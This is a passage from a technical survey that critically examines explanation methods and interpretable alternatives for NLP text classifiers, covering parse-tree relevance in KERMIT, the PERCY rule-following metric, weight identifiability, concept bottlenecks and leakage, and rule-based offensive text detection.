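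For the same reason, the gains on reviews don't show that grammar was responsible. A fragment such as "adjective: terrible" is useful mainly because of the word it contains. The comparison also favours the trees, because a CLS vector is a poor summary of a text before fine-tuning. When Zanzotto and colleagues trained BERT's layers too, adding trees still improved accuracy on both Yelp tasks, but by much less.

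Ranaldi, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2022) compared trees with words in *The Dark Side of the Language*, using KERMIT without a transformer to separate legal from illegal texts on the dark web. On forum posts, KERMIT was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for fine-tuned BERT and 54.6% for a network given only the sum of the word vectors. But a simple classifier given only parts of speech reached 64.3%, so most of KERMIT's advantage over the word-vector network may not need a tree. When they trained on drug listings and tested on forums, KERMIT scored 58.4% and fine-tuned BERT 50.7%, where guessing would score 50%.

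### What the coloured trees leave out

Zanzotto and colleagues illustrate the coloured trees with two Yelp reviews. A four-star review calls a restaurant "pricey but worth a trip for special occasions". A three-star review complains about a drink, then says "but the shaved ice was good". The word "but" and the structure around it have much more relevance in the tree for the three-star review than in the other tree, where they have little. Zanzotto and colleagues argue that "but" changes the verdict only in the three-star review, and that the trees therefore reveal the causal relation behind the decision.

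Two well-chosen examples show that the trees can look sensible, which is evidence of plausibility. Testing faithfulness would require removing "but" from many reviews and checking whether the label changed more often when the tree had marked the word as important.

The trees also cover only part of the calculation. *KERMITviz* (Ranaldi, Fallucchi and colleagues, 2022) freezes the transformer while tracing relevance, because the analysis is purely syntactic. Suppose the score for "negative" is 3.2, of which BERT's vector contributes 3.0 and the tree 0.2. The picture shows only how the 0.2 arose. Because the colours run from 0 to 1, the tree may look as vivid as one that contributed the full 3.2. A user needs to know the tree's share of the score before relying on the picture, and even that share can mislead when the transformer's vector contains the same information.

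### A memory of plain-language reasons

In *Combining Transformers with Natural Language Explanations*, Ruggeri, Lippi and Torroni (2021) gave a classifier of unfair clauses in online terms of service a set of reasons written by legal experts, which are easier to read than a tree. The experts wrote between 7 and 28 possible reasons for each of five types of unfairness, such as that the provider may end the contract without cause.

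The classifier works as follows:

1. A transformer turns the clause and every reason into vectors.
2. A small network compares the clause with each reason and gives the reason a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means that the classifier has selected the reason.
3. The classifier adds up the reasons' vectors, each multiplied by its score.
4. It joins the result to the clause's own vector, and a final layer chooses the label.

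In one version, Ruggeri and colleagues trained the classifier on labels alone. In another, they added a penalty whenever a reason that the experts had linked to the clause failed to outscore the other reasons by a margin. For a linked reason with score $a_+$ and another with score $a_-$, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\;0.5-a_++a_-)$$

The penalty is 0.2 for scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and zero for scores of 0.9 and 0.2. The table shows results for DistilBERT on 30 contracts. The F1 scores with memory are for the version with the penalty.

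| Type of unfair clause | F1, no memory | F1, with memory | Expert's reason ranked first, labels only | Expert's reason ranked first, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 0.447 | 0.504 | 27% | 77% |
| Unilateral change | 0.635 | 0.609 | 25% | 81% |
| Content removal | 0.620 | 0.670 | 32% | 43% |
| Limited liability | 0.670 | 0.686 | 10% | 22% |
| Unilateral termination | 0.748 | 0.737 | 7% | 44% |

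The differences in F1 were not statistically significant, so the memory did not clearly help or harm classification. The penalty made the classifier much better at finding the experts' reasons. The ranking percentages cover only the unfair clauses for which the classifier selected at least one reason. These made up 22 to 50% of unfair clauses without the penalty, depending on the type, and 96 to 100% with it.

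However, the penalty trains the classifier to select the same reasons as the experts, whether or not those reasons affect the label. It therefore makes the explanations more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. The final layer also receives the clause's vector, so it can predict the label without using the reasons. Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that measuring interpretability would require studies with people, which they did not have.

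They also tested the memory on Wikipedia sentences. The classifier had to decide whether a sentence made a claim, and the memory held up to 642 pieces of evidence. On the largest set, DistilBERT's F1 score was 0.451 without the memory and between 0.423 and 0.453 with it. One sentence argued that natural explanations of religion make gods unnecessary. A version of BERT trained with the penalty correctly labelled it a claim, but the evidence it ranked highest was the Catholic teaching that people can know God's existence with certainty. This evidence would badly mislead a reader who took it as the reason for the label.

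### Did the right clause decide?

The coloured trees and selected reasons were not independently checked against the decision. In *PERCY*, Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023) tried to provide such a check for classifiers that are supposed to follow the "A but B" rule about clauses. They argued that accuracy can't show whether a classifier follows the rule. In "the casting was not bad but the movie was horrible", a classifier could reach the correct label by reacting to "bad" in the first clause instead of using the second.

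PERCY calculates word scores with LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients. A positive score $w_i$ supports the positive label and a negative one supports the negative label. Each word's contribution is

$$c_i=\begin{cases}w_i\,P(\text{positive}) & \text{if } w_i\ge 0\\ |w_i|\,P(\text{negative}) & \text{if } w_i<0\end{cases}$$

The contributions of the words before "but" add up to $E_A$, and those after it to $E_B$. A sentence scores 1 if the label is correct, $E_B$ is greater than $E_A$, and the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. Otherwise it scores 0. The same rule applies to "yet". For "though" and "while", the clause before the keyword has to contribute more. A classifier's PERCY score is the share of test sentences that score 1.

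Suppose the classifier gives the example a 0.92 probability of being negative, and LIME gives "not" +0.10, "bad" −0.20, "horrible" −0.50 and the other words zero. Then

$$E_A=0.10\times 0.08+0.20\times 0.92\approx 0.19\qquad\qquad E_B=0.50\times 0.92=0.46$$

The label is correct and the clause after "but" contributed more, so only the significance test remains.

Gupta and colleagues built 40 classifiers by combining two kinds of network, five kinds of word vector, fixed or fine-tuned vectors, and training with or without *distillation*. In distillation, the network learns partly from the correct labels and partly from a copy of its own predictions adjusted to obey a rule. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016) applied this method to the "A but B" rule. Gupta and colleagues counted 28 of the 40 classifiers as designed to capture such rules. They tested the classifiers on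 1,078 film-review sentences from SST-2 and roughly 5,000 tweets, all containing one of the keywords.

The table shows some SST-2 results for convolutional networks. Word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas ELMo, a pre-trained recurrent network, gives it a vector that depends on the context. SentiBERT extends BERT with a mechanism that combines phrases along a parse tree.

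| Word vectors and training | Accuracy | PERCY with LIME | PERCY with SHAP | PERCY with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 75.4% | 13.4% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| Word2vec, distillation | 74.3% | 13.2% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| ELMo, distillation | 82.2% | 24.7% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| BERT, distillation | 82.4% | 20.6% | 18.6% | 17.6% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 22.7% | 20.6% | 19.6% |
| SentiBERT | 88.1% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 5.9% |

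ELMo's 24.7% was the highest score of any classifier on either dataset. Accuracy was almost unrelated to PERCY score, and the rank correlation between them never exceeded 0.15. ELMo and BERT with distillation were almost equally accurate, but their PERCY scores differed by four points. SentiBERT, the model with parse trees, was more accurate than either and scored far lower. Distillation made little difference with word2vec, which agrees with an earlier finding by Krishna and colleagues that distillation changed accuracy on "but" sentences only from 78.7% to 79.0%, averaged over 100 training runs.

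### Can PERCY itself be trusted?

A sentence also scores 0 if the right clause contributed more but the difference was not significant, so a PERCY score below 25% doesn't mean that the classifiers used the wrong clause in over 75% of sentences. Each significance test is based on very few words. Gupta and colleagues don't name the test, but with a common $t$-test on the word contributions, the example above has a p-value of about 0.56, so it scores 0 although $E_B$ is more than twice $E_A$.

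The problem is worst when one word decides the label. Suppose "horrible" has the only non-zero score in the sentence, which has five words before "but" and four after it. Randomly shuffling these nine scores would put the non-zero one in the second clause four times out of nine, so the p-value is 0.44, however large the score is. PERCY would therefore reject a classifier that based its decision entirely on "horrible", the word that should decide the label. It favours classifiers that spread their evidence over many words.

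The scoring rule can also credit a clause that opposed the label. Suppose a classifier gives a sentence a 0.55 probability of being negative. Its first clause contains a word scored −0.3, and its second contains a word scored +0.5. The clauses' contributions are then 0.3 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17 and 0.5 × 0.45 ≈ 0.23. By this measure, the second clause contributed more to the negative label, although its only scored word supported the positive label.

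Some of the test sentences don't fit the rule either. *An Analysis of Logic Rule Dissemination in Sentiment Classifiers* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2022), an earlier study of 16 of these classifiers, found its 1,078 SST-2 sentences by searching only for "but". One of them says that a sequel not only fails but also makes viewers doubt their fondness for the first film. Both halves are negative, so a classifier that relies on the first half still gets the right label. The 2023 study illustrates "A yet B" with "Even though we can't travel yet we can enjoy each other", where "yet" refers to time and doesn't join the clauses.

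Even in real contrasts, the rule doesn't always identify the clause that should determine the label. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* reports that training with the rule lowered performance on a set of customer reviews.

The three explanation methods ranked the classifiers similarly, which Gupta and colleagues take as evidence that PERCY is robust. But for all six convolutional networks with ELMo, BERT or SentiBERT vectors and no distillation, the SST-2 score is 2.0 percentage points lower with SHAP than with LIME, and 3.0 points lower with integrated gradients than with LIME. Separate calculations would be unlikely to differ by the same amounts every time, so the similar rankings are weak support. Even real agreement would not rule out an error shared by all three methods, and the word scores themselves may be unfaithful.

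Some of the accuracies are also hard to believe. Gupta and colleagues report 97.5% for a convolutional network with fine-tuned ELMo vectors, while Krishna and colleagues measured 86.5% for nearly the same design on "but" sentences from the same collection. Test sentences in the training data could explain the gap, though there is no direct evidence of this. If the accuracies are inflated, their lack of correlation with PERCY is less informative.

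Finally, all 40 classifiers placed convolutional or recurrent layers on top of the word vectors, so none was a standard fine-tuned transformer. A convolutional layer that processes three to five words at a time may combine clauses quite differently from BERT's attention layers.

A more direct test is to give the classifier one clause at a time. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) did this with 410 sentences whose clauses had opposite sentiments and whose clause after "but" matched the correct label. The classifier was right on 84.63% of the full sentences and 84.39% of the second clauses alone, a difference of one sentence. This suggests that the second clause usually contains enough evidence for the correct label. The classifier might have been right about different sentences in the two tests, so the result doesn't prove that this evidence decided the label of the full sentence. Still, it fits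 poorly with the idea that classifiers rarely use the right clause, and PERCY's strict scoring may explain much of the conflict.

### Different weights, identical predictions

Even a perfect measure of what the tree contributes to the score would not show what a hybrid model relies on. Suppose $f$ is a readable feature, such as the number of negations, and the transformer's vector contains a number $h$ that always equals $f$. Each row of the table is a possible formula for the score.

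| Formula | Ordinary text, $h=f=1$ | Only $f$ set to 0 | Only $h$ set to 0 | Text edited so that both are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2h+0f$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $0h+2f$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $1h+1f$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $5h-3f$ | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 |

All four formulas give the same prediction for every real text, so a developer can't tell them apart with any amount of test data. In all four, each extra negation raises the score by 2. But a developer who read the weight on $f$ as its importance would conclude that negations don't matter in the model with $2h+0f$, and that they lower the score in the model with $5h-3f$.

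The same is true for whole vectors. With a redundant feature $f=a\cdot h$, as in feature joining, for any number $t$

$$w\cdot h+v f=(w-ta)\cdot h+(v+t)f$$

Training can therefore move any amount of weight between the transformer and the feature without changing any label. Statisticians call such weights *not identifiable*.

The weights that training ends with depend on details that have nothing to do with language. For instance, a penalty on large weights favours $1h+1f$ when both numbers are on the same scale. If a change of units makes the values of $f$ ten times larger, 99% of the score comes from $f$ under the same penalty.

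In practice, the overlap is considerable but incomplete. Probes usually recover syntactic information, but *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of early research on BERT, reports that they could not recover the labels of distant parent nodes in the syntax tree. When the overlap is incomplete, the weight on a feature is identifiable in principle, but the estimate can be very imprecise. In ordinary linear regression, if $h$ predicts 99% of the variation in $f$, the standard error of the weight on $f$ is ten times as large as it would be with no overlap.

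For KERMIT, this means that two equally accurate models could produce very differently coloured trees for the same review. One might take its evidence about "but" from the tree and colour it red, while the other takes the same evidence from BERT and leaves the tree dark.

### Testing the readable part

*Ablation* means removing one part of the model and measuring the effect. In the table above, setting only $f$ to zero shows how much the model depends on the supplied feature, but not how much it depends on negations, because $h$ may contain the same information. For KERMIT, one could leave BERT's text unchanged and supply the parse tree of a different review. If the probabilities hardly changed, the coloured tree would be irrelevant to the decision, however sensible it looked. A large change would be harder to interpret, because the model never received mismatched trees in training.

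Ruggeri and colleagues already use a form of ablation during training. To decide which reasons to keep in a small memory, one version of their system compares the classifier's loss with and without the memory. For a clause $x$ with correct label $y$ and memory $M$, it multiplies each reason's score by

$$e^{\mathcal{L}(x)-\mathcal{L}(x\mid M)}=\frac{p(y\mid x,M)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

If the memory raises the probability of the correct label from 0.6 to 0.9, this factor is 1.5. Reporting the factor for the predicted label with every decision would show users when the displayed reasons had no effect.

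Another solution is to remove the transformer's direct route to the label, so that all the information has to pass through the readable part. In the memory model, the final layer would receive only the selected reasons, not the clause's own vector. The label would then depend on the reasons' scores, but those scores could still carry hidden information. For example, the transformer could learn to give one reason a score of 0.7 whenever a clause seemed unfair, whether or not the reason applied. A person would have to check both that the selected reasons determined the label and that they fit their clauses.

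A rule applied at the end is easier to follow. Krishna and colleagues tested such a method, called *projection*, alongside distillation. The network first predicts probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ for the full sentence. If the sentence has the form "A but B", it also predicts $p(y\mid B)$ for the second clause alone. The final probability is proportional to

$$p(y\mid x)\,e^{6\,p(y\mid B)}$$

Suppose the network gives the full sentence a 0.40 probability of being negative, but gives the second clause 0.97. The rule then raises the sentence's probability of being negative to over 0.99. Comparing the predictions before and after the rule shows that the second clause changed the label, but how the network judged that clause remains hidden.

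Projection, which applies a visible rule to every "but", raised a convolutional network's average accuracy on "but" sentences from 78.7% to 83.4%. With ELMo vectors, the improvement was no longer significant. Projection also lowered average accuracy on the sentences whose sentiment was clearest to human raters.

*Intervention* changes the information itself, wherever the model stores it. The simplest way is to edit the text and parse it again, which changes $h$ and $f$ together. All four formulas in the table then give the same result, so the test measures the role of the property rather than of one input. For "A but B", one could keep "the movie was horrible" and replace the first clause in turn with praise, criticism and neutral statements. If the label stays negative each time but changes when the second clause becomes favourable, the second clause determines the label.

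Researchers can also intervene inside the network, as in amnesic probing. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) did this with a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, and measured only the part of the effect that influenced the choice between two particular labels. To check the method, the paper planted artificial cues for each label in the training data, and the method correctly ranked them as the most important evidence.

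Planted cues would be an especially strict test of a hybrid model, because its two parts have separate inputs. One could train KERMIT with a special token that determines the label and appears in BERT's input but not in the parse tree. The model's predictions would then depend on the token, so any phrase highlighted in the coloured tree would be the wrong explanation.

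## Can a classifier made only of readable features or rules replace the transformer?

Developers can prevent the transformer from predicting the label directly by giving the final model only named features or rules. The model's calculation is then itself the explanation. Some of these classifiers perform nearly as well as transformers, but several of the closest use a neural network to work out the features.

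### Reading a decision from three features

Suppose a logistic regression classifies film reviews using three features: the sentiment of the words after "but", the sentiment of the words before it, and the number of negations. A lexicon supplies the word scores, and the program flips the sign of a score that follows a negation, so "not bad" counts as +1. Like the regression that predicted errors from linguistic features, this one multiplies each feature's value by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total $s$ into a probability. Here, the probability of a positive label is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The table shows the calculation for "the casting was not bad but the movie was horrible".

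| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment after "but" | −2 | 1.2 | −2.4 |
| Sentiment before "but" | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Number of negations | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Constant | | | +0.2 |
| Total $s$ | | | −2.0 |

The probability of a positive label is 0.12, and the clause after "but" decided it. A reader can also calculate the effect of an edit in advance. A neutral second clause would give a total of 0.4 and a probability of 0.60. Swapping the two descriptions would give a total of 0.1 and a probability of 0.52, which suits a mildly favourable review.

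Software often reports each contribution relative to an average text by subtracting the feature's average value before multiplying by the weight. If reviews contain 0.5 negations on average, the one negation here contributes −0.15 instead of −0.3.

### Word counts, grammar and unnamed numbers

In *LinguaSynth*, Zhang and Mo (2025) trained a logistic regression to sort newsgroup messages into 20 topics. Its largest group of inputs is about 20,000 word weights, which are high for words that are frequent in a message but rare elsewhere. The other inputs describe parts of speech, kinds of names (such as people and organisations) and meaning. The inputs for meaning are 600 coordinates of learned vectors, half from GloVe, which represents words, and half from Doc2Vec, which represents whole documents.

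| Inputs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word weights | 82.16% |
| Word weights and parts of speech | 81.86% |
| Word weights and names | 81.03% |
| Word weights and learned vectors | 84.47% |
| Word weights, learned vectors and pairs of neighbouring parts of speech | 84.89% |

Zhang and Mo report a relative improvement of 3.32% over word weights, or 2.73 percentage points. Learned vectors, whose coordinates have no names, contributed 2.31 of those points. Grammatical features added the remaining 0.42, or about 32 of the 7,532 test messages. On the development data, which developers use to choose between versions, the same grammatical features lowered accuracy from 92.13% to 91.96%, so their gain on the test data may be due to chance.

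Zhang and Mo did not run a transformer for comparison, so their experiment cannot show whether their system could replace one. The system is also less readable than one might expect of a logistic regression. They compressed the part-of-speech pairs into 1,500 mixtures, so no weight belongs to a single pair such as "adjective, then noun".

### Seventeen features for textual entailment

A much smaller set of features came close to a transformer on one version of a task similar to MNLI. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) presents SLITE, a system that decides whether one sentence follows from another. SLITE extracts the nouns and verbs of both sentences, with their modifiers, and looks up their relations in ConceptNet, a public network of word meanings and everyday knowledge. It then labels each item in the second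 sentence by its relation to the items in the first: equivalent or more general, more specific, opposite, or unrelated. "A person is walking" follows from "A blonde woman is walking" partly because "person" is more general than "woman".

Seventeen features summarise these relations for a logistic regression. One of the most influential is

$$E_8=\frac{\rho_{eq}+0.1\,\rho_{sp}}{1+\rho_{nr}H}$$

where $\rho_{eq}$, $\rho_{sp}$ and $\rho_{nr}$ are the shares of equivalent or more general, more specific and unrelated items, and $H$ is an entropy calculated from word similarities. If any item is an opposite, $E_8$ is zero. For a second sentence with one equivalent and one more specific item, it is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55.

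SLITE labeled 83% of the test pairs correctly in SICK, a dataset of 9,927 sentence pairs with three labels. When Torres-Moreno and colleagues removed the neutral pairs, which make up 57% of the test set, SLITE's accuracy was 96%, against 98% for RoBERTa and 92% for an earlier readable system. The two-point gap with RoBERTa applies only to this easier test. With all three labels, BERT scored 88.7% and SLITE 85.9% on the pairs whose labels later annotators left unchanged.

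After training on the annotators' new labels, SLITE scored 50.8% and BERT 29.4% on the pairs whose labels had changed. Torres-Moreno and colleagues take this as evidence that SLITE generalises better. But by their description, the test counted the old labels as correct, so a classifier that had learned the new labels well should have scored badly.

The explanations are sometimes very useful for tracing errors. In one pair, a woman puts away an instrument in the first sentence and plays it in the second. SLITE gave a 0.995 probability that the second sentence follows from the first. The contributions show that the word-matching features caused the error. The developers traced it to ConceptNet, which associates instruments with playing but doesn't record that putting an instrument away and playing it exclude each other.

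Other explanations are hard to follow despite having only 17 parts. Nine of the features are averages, entropies or similar statistics of word-vector similarities. The largest contribution to one correct decision, +1.15, came from the entropy of a similarity table after more specific terms were removed. Few users could say what this means for the sentence, even though the description is precise.

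Torres-Moreno and colleagues did not test SLITE on HANS. The eight features based on nouns and verbs ignore word order, so they have the same values whether "The judge called the lawyer" is paired with itself or with "The lawyer called the judge". Only the features based on individual words could distinguish the two pairs.

### How to write a rule for offensive text

A rule system can be easier to read than a set of weights because one matching rule is enough to explain a decision. Gémes, Kovács and colleagues (2021), in *Offensive text detection on English Twitter*, wrote rules over Abstract Meaning Representations. These are graphs that link the concepts in a sentence by roles, such as who acts and on whom. In a tweet that shames the media, an arrow labelled ARG1 leads from "shame" to "media". The procedure has four steps:

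1. A parser turns every training text into a graph.
2. A program lists frequent pieces of these graphs, with at most two arrows each, and uses a decision tree to rank them by how well they separate offensive from harmless texts.
3. A person accepts, rejects or edits the suggestions while checking how many training texts each rule flags correctly and incorrectly.
4. The finished system labels a text offensive if at least one rule matches.

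The rule "shame, with any object" correctly flagged 202 training tweets and wrongly flagged 43, a precision of 82%. The program then suggested keeping only certain objects, including "media", "you", "party" and "government". The narrower rule correctly flagged 103 tweets and wrongly flagged 8, which raised precision to 93% but missed almost half of the offensive tweets the first rule had caught.

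The complete system for 2021 consists of seven graph patterns and 19 single words, such as "bastard", "useless" and "clown". Most of its matches come from the single words, so it is mainly a lexicon. Anyone can check it for faults before using it. For example, one pattern matches "kill" with a person as its object, so it would probably flag a news report that a bomb had killed three people.

On the official test, the rules had a precision of 87.2% and a recall of 45.1%, while BERT had 80.3% and 95.2%. The rules had the highest precision of any system in the contest but missed more than half of the offensive tweets. Their F1 score on offensive tweets was 59.5. Flagging every tweet would have scored about 77, since the published figures imply that about 62% of the test tweets were offensive.

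### Do rules work better on unfamiliar text?

In *Offensive Text Detection Across Languages and Datasets Using Rule-based and Hybrid Methods*, Gémes, Kovács and Recski extended the comparison to five datasets from two contest series, HASOC and GermEval. They wrote a separate set of rules for each dataset and tested a simple hybrid that flags a text if either BERT or a rule does. The table gives results for offensive texts. "Other language" means a multilingual BERT trained on German for the English tests and on English for the German ones.

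| Test data | Rules, precision | Rules, recall | Rules, F1 | BERT trained on the same dataset, F1 | BERT trained on the other language, F1 | Other-language BERT or rules, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, HASOC 2019 | 73.2 | 35.1 | 47.4 | 66.2 | 50.4 | 58.9 |
| English, HASOC 2020 | 95.3 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 91.5 | 33.1 | 83.9 |
| English, HASOC 2021 | 87.2 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 84.1 | 37.1 | 65.7 |
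| German, HASOC 2020 | 92.4 | 28.3 | 43.4 | 72.0 | 52.9 | 61.9 |
| German, GermEval 2021 | 65.4 | 9.7 | 16.9 | 30.2 | 29.1 | 36.6 |

Gémes and colleagues conclude that rules and hybrids can outperform deep models across datasets and languages. Their hybrid beat a BERT trained on other-language data on all five datasets, and their rules alone beat it on two. However, they had written each set of rules using training data from the dataset it was tested on, which this BERT had not seen. When BERT could also learn from that data, it always beat the rules.

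The rules also scored lower than BERT models trained on data from a different contest in the same language, even though the rules still had this advantage. On German HASOC texts, BERT trained on GermEval scored 62.5, against 43.4 for the rules. On GermEval texts, BERT trained on German HASOC data scored 19.2, against 16.9 for the rules. The rules outperformed BERT only when BERT was applied across languages.

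The combined F1 scores for offensive and harmless texts overstate the rules' performance. They were calculated from precision and recall averaged over the two classes, which gives the English 2021 rules 67.7. The official method, averaging the two classes' F1 scores, gives 61.6.

Applying rules to data their authors did not use is a fairer test of robustness. The 2021 study did this with tweets from the 2019 and 2020 contests.

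| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written for 2021 | 91.9 | 53.2 | 67.4 |
| Rules written for 2019 and 2020 | 91.3 | 64.2 | 75.4 |
| BERT trained on all three years | 80.5 | 86.8 | 83.6 |

The 2021 rules were as precise as those written for the earlier years, but their recall was 11 points lower. This makes sense, since most insults remain insults from year to year while the targets and topics change. BERT, however, had trained on all three years, so a fair comparison of robustness would require training it on the 2021 data alone and testing it on the same earlier tweets. Neither study reports this experiment, so the claim that rules offer transparency without losing robustness remains unproven.

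The rules did raise fewer false alarms, wrongly flagging 3.1% of the harmless tweets in this test, compared with 13.9% for BERT. But a developer could probably reduce BERT's false alarms by flagging only tweets with a very high predicted probability of being offensive, and neither study compares the systems at equal recall.

In a sample of 150 tweets, 65 of them offensive, the rules missed 24 offensive tweets and made one false alarm. BERT missed 10 and made 13 false alarms. The rules wrongly flagged a tweet containing "you disgrace yourself", an error fully explained by the word "disgrace" in the rule list. For the insults the rules missed, the only explanation is that no rule covered them.

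### Letting a neural network detect the concepts

In a *concept bottleneck*, a neural network scores a text on named concepts, such as "sarcastic" or "mentions poor service", and a second, simpler model predicts the label from these scores alone. *ClinStructor* (2025) describes Text Bottleneck Models, which use a language model to propose concepts, train a classifier on them, and then look for more concepts in the texts with the largest errors. Text Bottleneck Models were evaluated on datasets of only about 250 examples.

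Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, used a list of adjectives from social scientists to recognise hate speech and replies that oppose it. They asked Llama 3.1 whether each adjective described the text, and scored the adjective by the probability that the answer starts with "yes". The table gives macro-F1, which counts every label equally, averaged over five datasets.

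| Final classifier | Input | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | conventional text features | 0.514 |
| Logistic regression | adjective scores | 0.670 |
| Small neural network with a gate | adjective scores | 0.685 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, base size | text | 0.678 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, large size | text | 0.713 |

The logistic regression on adjective scores nearly matched the smaller transformer, and readers can see how much each adjective contributed to its decisions, as in the film-review example. The small neural network did slightly better, but its hidden layer combines the adjectives, so readers cannot interpret its weights in the same way. These comparisons use average scores, and results differed greatly between tasks. The small network scored 0.630 on classifying types of counter-speech, such as humour or denunciation, while the large transformer scored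 0.746. A list of adjectives may not capture the differences between these types of reply.

*Explainable Classification and the Limits of Language Understanding in Language Models* (Zangari, 2025) combined neural detectors of emotion, irony, topic and offensiveness with word lists and simple measurements such as text length. A selection procedure kept 94 of the 383 features for detecting sexism and 350 for classifying IMDB reviews.

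| Final classifier | Sexism, accuracy | Sexism, F1 | IMDB, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88.1% | 64.6 | 87.3% |
| XGBoost | 90.7% | 77.0 | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa on the text | 94.6% | 79.6 | 93.5% |

XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, came within three points of RoBERTa's F1 score on sexism. Logistic regression, which is much easier to read, was 15 points behind. Zangari explained XGBoost's decisions with SHAP, so the system still depends on a post-hoc method for its final step.

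Zangari reports that explanations of XGBoost based on named features had higher comprehensiveness than word highlights for RoBERTa (0.257 against 0.118 on sexism), but slightly worse sufficiency. However, the tests set XGBoost's features to typical values but replaced RoBERTa's words with an unknown-word token, so the scores may partly reflect how each model responds to these changes.

A classifier can also learn its own concepts. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attached small modules to several layers of a transformer and predicted the label only from the modules' outputs. After training, a language model named each output based on the phrases that activated it most. The system performed similarly to an ordinary ModernBERT on toxic comments but did worse than RoBERTa on classifying emotions, especially rare ones. To test whether the classifier used these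 outputs, the researchers removed the ones that most supported a prediction and compared the effect with removing the same number at random. This test doesn't show whether the names are accurate.

### Extra information in concept scores

Even an accurate concept score can carry hidden information, like the scores for the legal reasons. Suppose the concept is "mentions a social group" and the four kinds of text in the table are equally common.

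| Mentions a group | Hateful | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 0.8 |
| no | yes | 0.2 |
| no | no | 0.1 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "yes", the detector is always right about whether a text mentions a group. In this example, mentioning a group is unrelated to being hateful, but the exact score is enough to identify the hateful texts. A decision tree could use the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 to label every text correctly, and a user would wrongly conclude that the tree had based its labels on whether the texts mention a group.

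*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this *task leakage* and defines it with mutual information $I$, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. It occurs when

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

where $\hat C_i$ is the score for concept $i$, $C_i$ is its true value and $Y$ is the label. In the example, the left side is one bit and the right side is zero. *Inter-concept leakage* means that a score reveals more about another concept than the true values would. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns both definitions into measures. Rounding the scores to "yes" or "no" would remove the leak in the example, but it would also discard real differences of degree.

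Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues used exact probabilities, so their classifiers could exploit such leaks. Llama had not been fine-tuned on the hate-speech labels, but its probability for one adjective may still vary with other properties of the text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes testing for leaks by predicting the label from only the concepts least related to it, once with their true values and once with the detector's scores. If the scores work better, they contain extra information about the label. The test requires human labels for the concepts, and it cannot be applied directly to outputs named only after training.

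Low leakage doesn't prove that the concepts decide the label, because a model can also avoid leakage by ignoring its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four concept-bottleneck designs for images. Task leakage was 0.052 for the standard design and 0.108 for the worst, but only 0.002 for one that predicts the label from the image instead of the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that extra information isn't necessarily undesirable. Restricting a model to its concepts can substantially reduce accuracy if it has been relying on information that bypasses them.

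### When named features are still hard to interpret

Correlated features can make the weights misleading, as in hybrid models. In SLITE, for example, two features multiply the same word-matching score by different penalties, one for opposites and one for more specific terms. When a sentence pair contains neither, the two features have the same value, and only the sum of their weights affects the prediction. Reporting the combined contribution of such features would be more reliable than reporting each separately, and retraining on different samples would show how much each weight varies.

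This may also explain an odd result in SLITE. One feature measures the average similarity of the words that remain after opposites are removed, and high values were expected to support entailment. In the motorcyclist pair, where the second sentence does follow from the first, the feature counted slightly against entailment (−0.25). A related feature may have supported entailment in its place, but the published results don't establish this.

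The number of features is another obstacle. In Zangari's example, XGBoost labelled a post sexist because of many features, and the post described acting on one's emotions as "female behavior". The full explanation lists eight features, but they account for only 47% of the total importance, and the rest is spread over features it doesn't name. The version for users showed only five. Twenty-one people rated their satisfaction with XGBoost's explanations at an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for RoBERTa's highlighted words. Neither kind significantly increased trust.

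A classifier may be able to use fewer features without losing accuracy. On AG News, *AnyBottle* (2026) reached 90.4% with about 94 concepts, the same as a linear model with 31,477 features from a sparse autoencoder. However, 94 concepts are still a lot to read for a task with four news topics.

A feature with a readable name may not measure what the name describes. The two most important features for the "female behavior" post were words about "student life & youths" and "fashion & style", neither of which the post discusses. RoBERTa highlighted "female", "behavior" and "guys", which are at least the relevant words. The rules for offensive text have the same problem, because the English graphs come from a parser that is itself a transformer. If the parser attaches "shame" to the wrong object, the user can see which rule matched but not why the parser made the mistake.

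Zangari accepts opaque detectors if developers have tested them thoroughly. If a detector's decisions also need explaining, Zangari suggests replacing it with a smaller readable system. An irony detector, for instance, could use its own set of named features. Each replacement may reduce accuracy further, and some of the new features may need neural detectors too.
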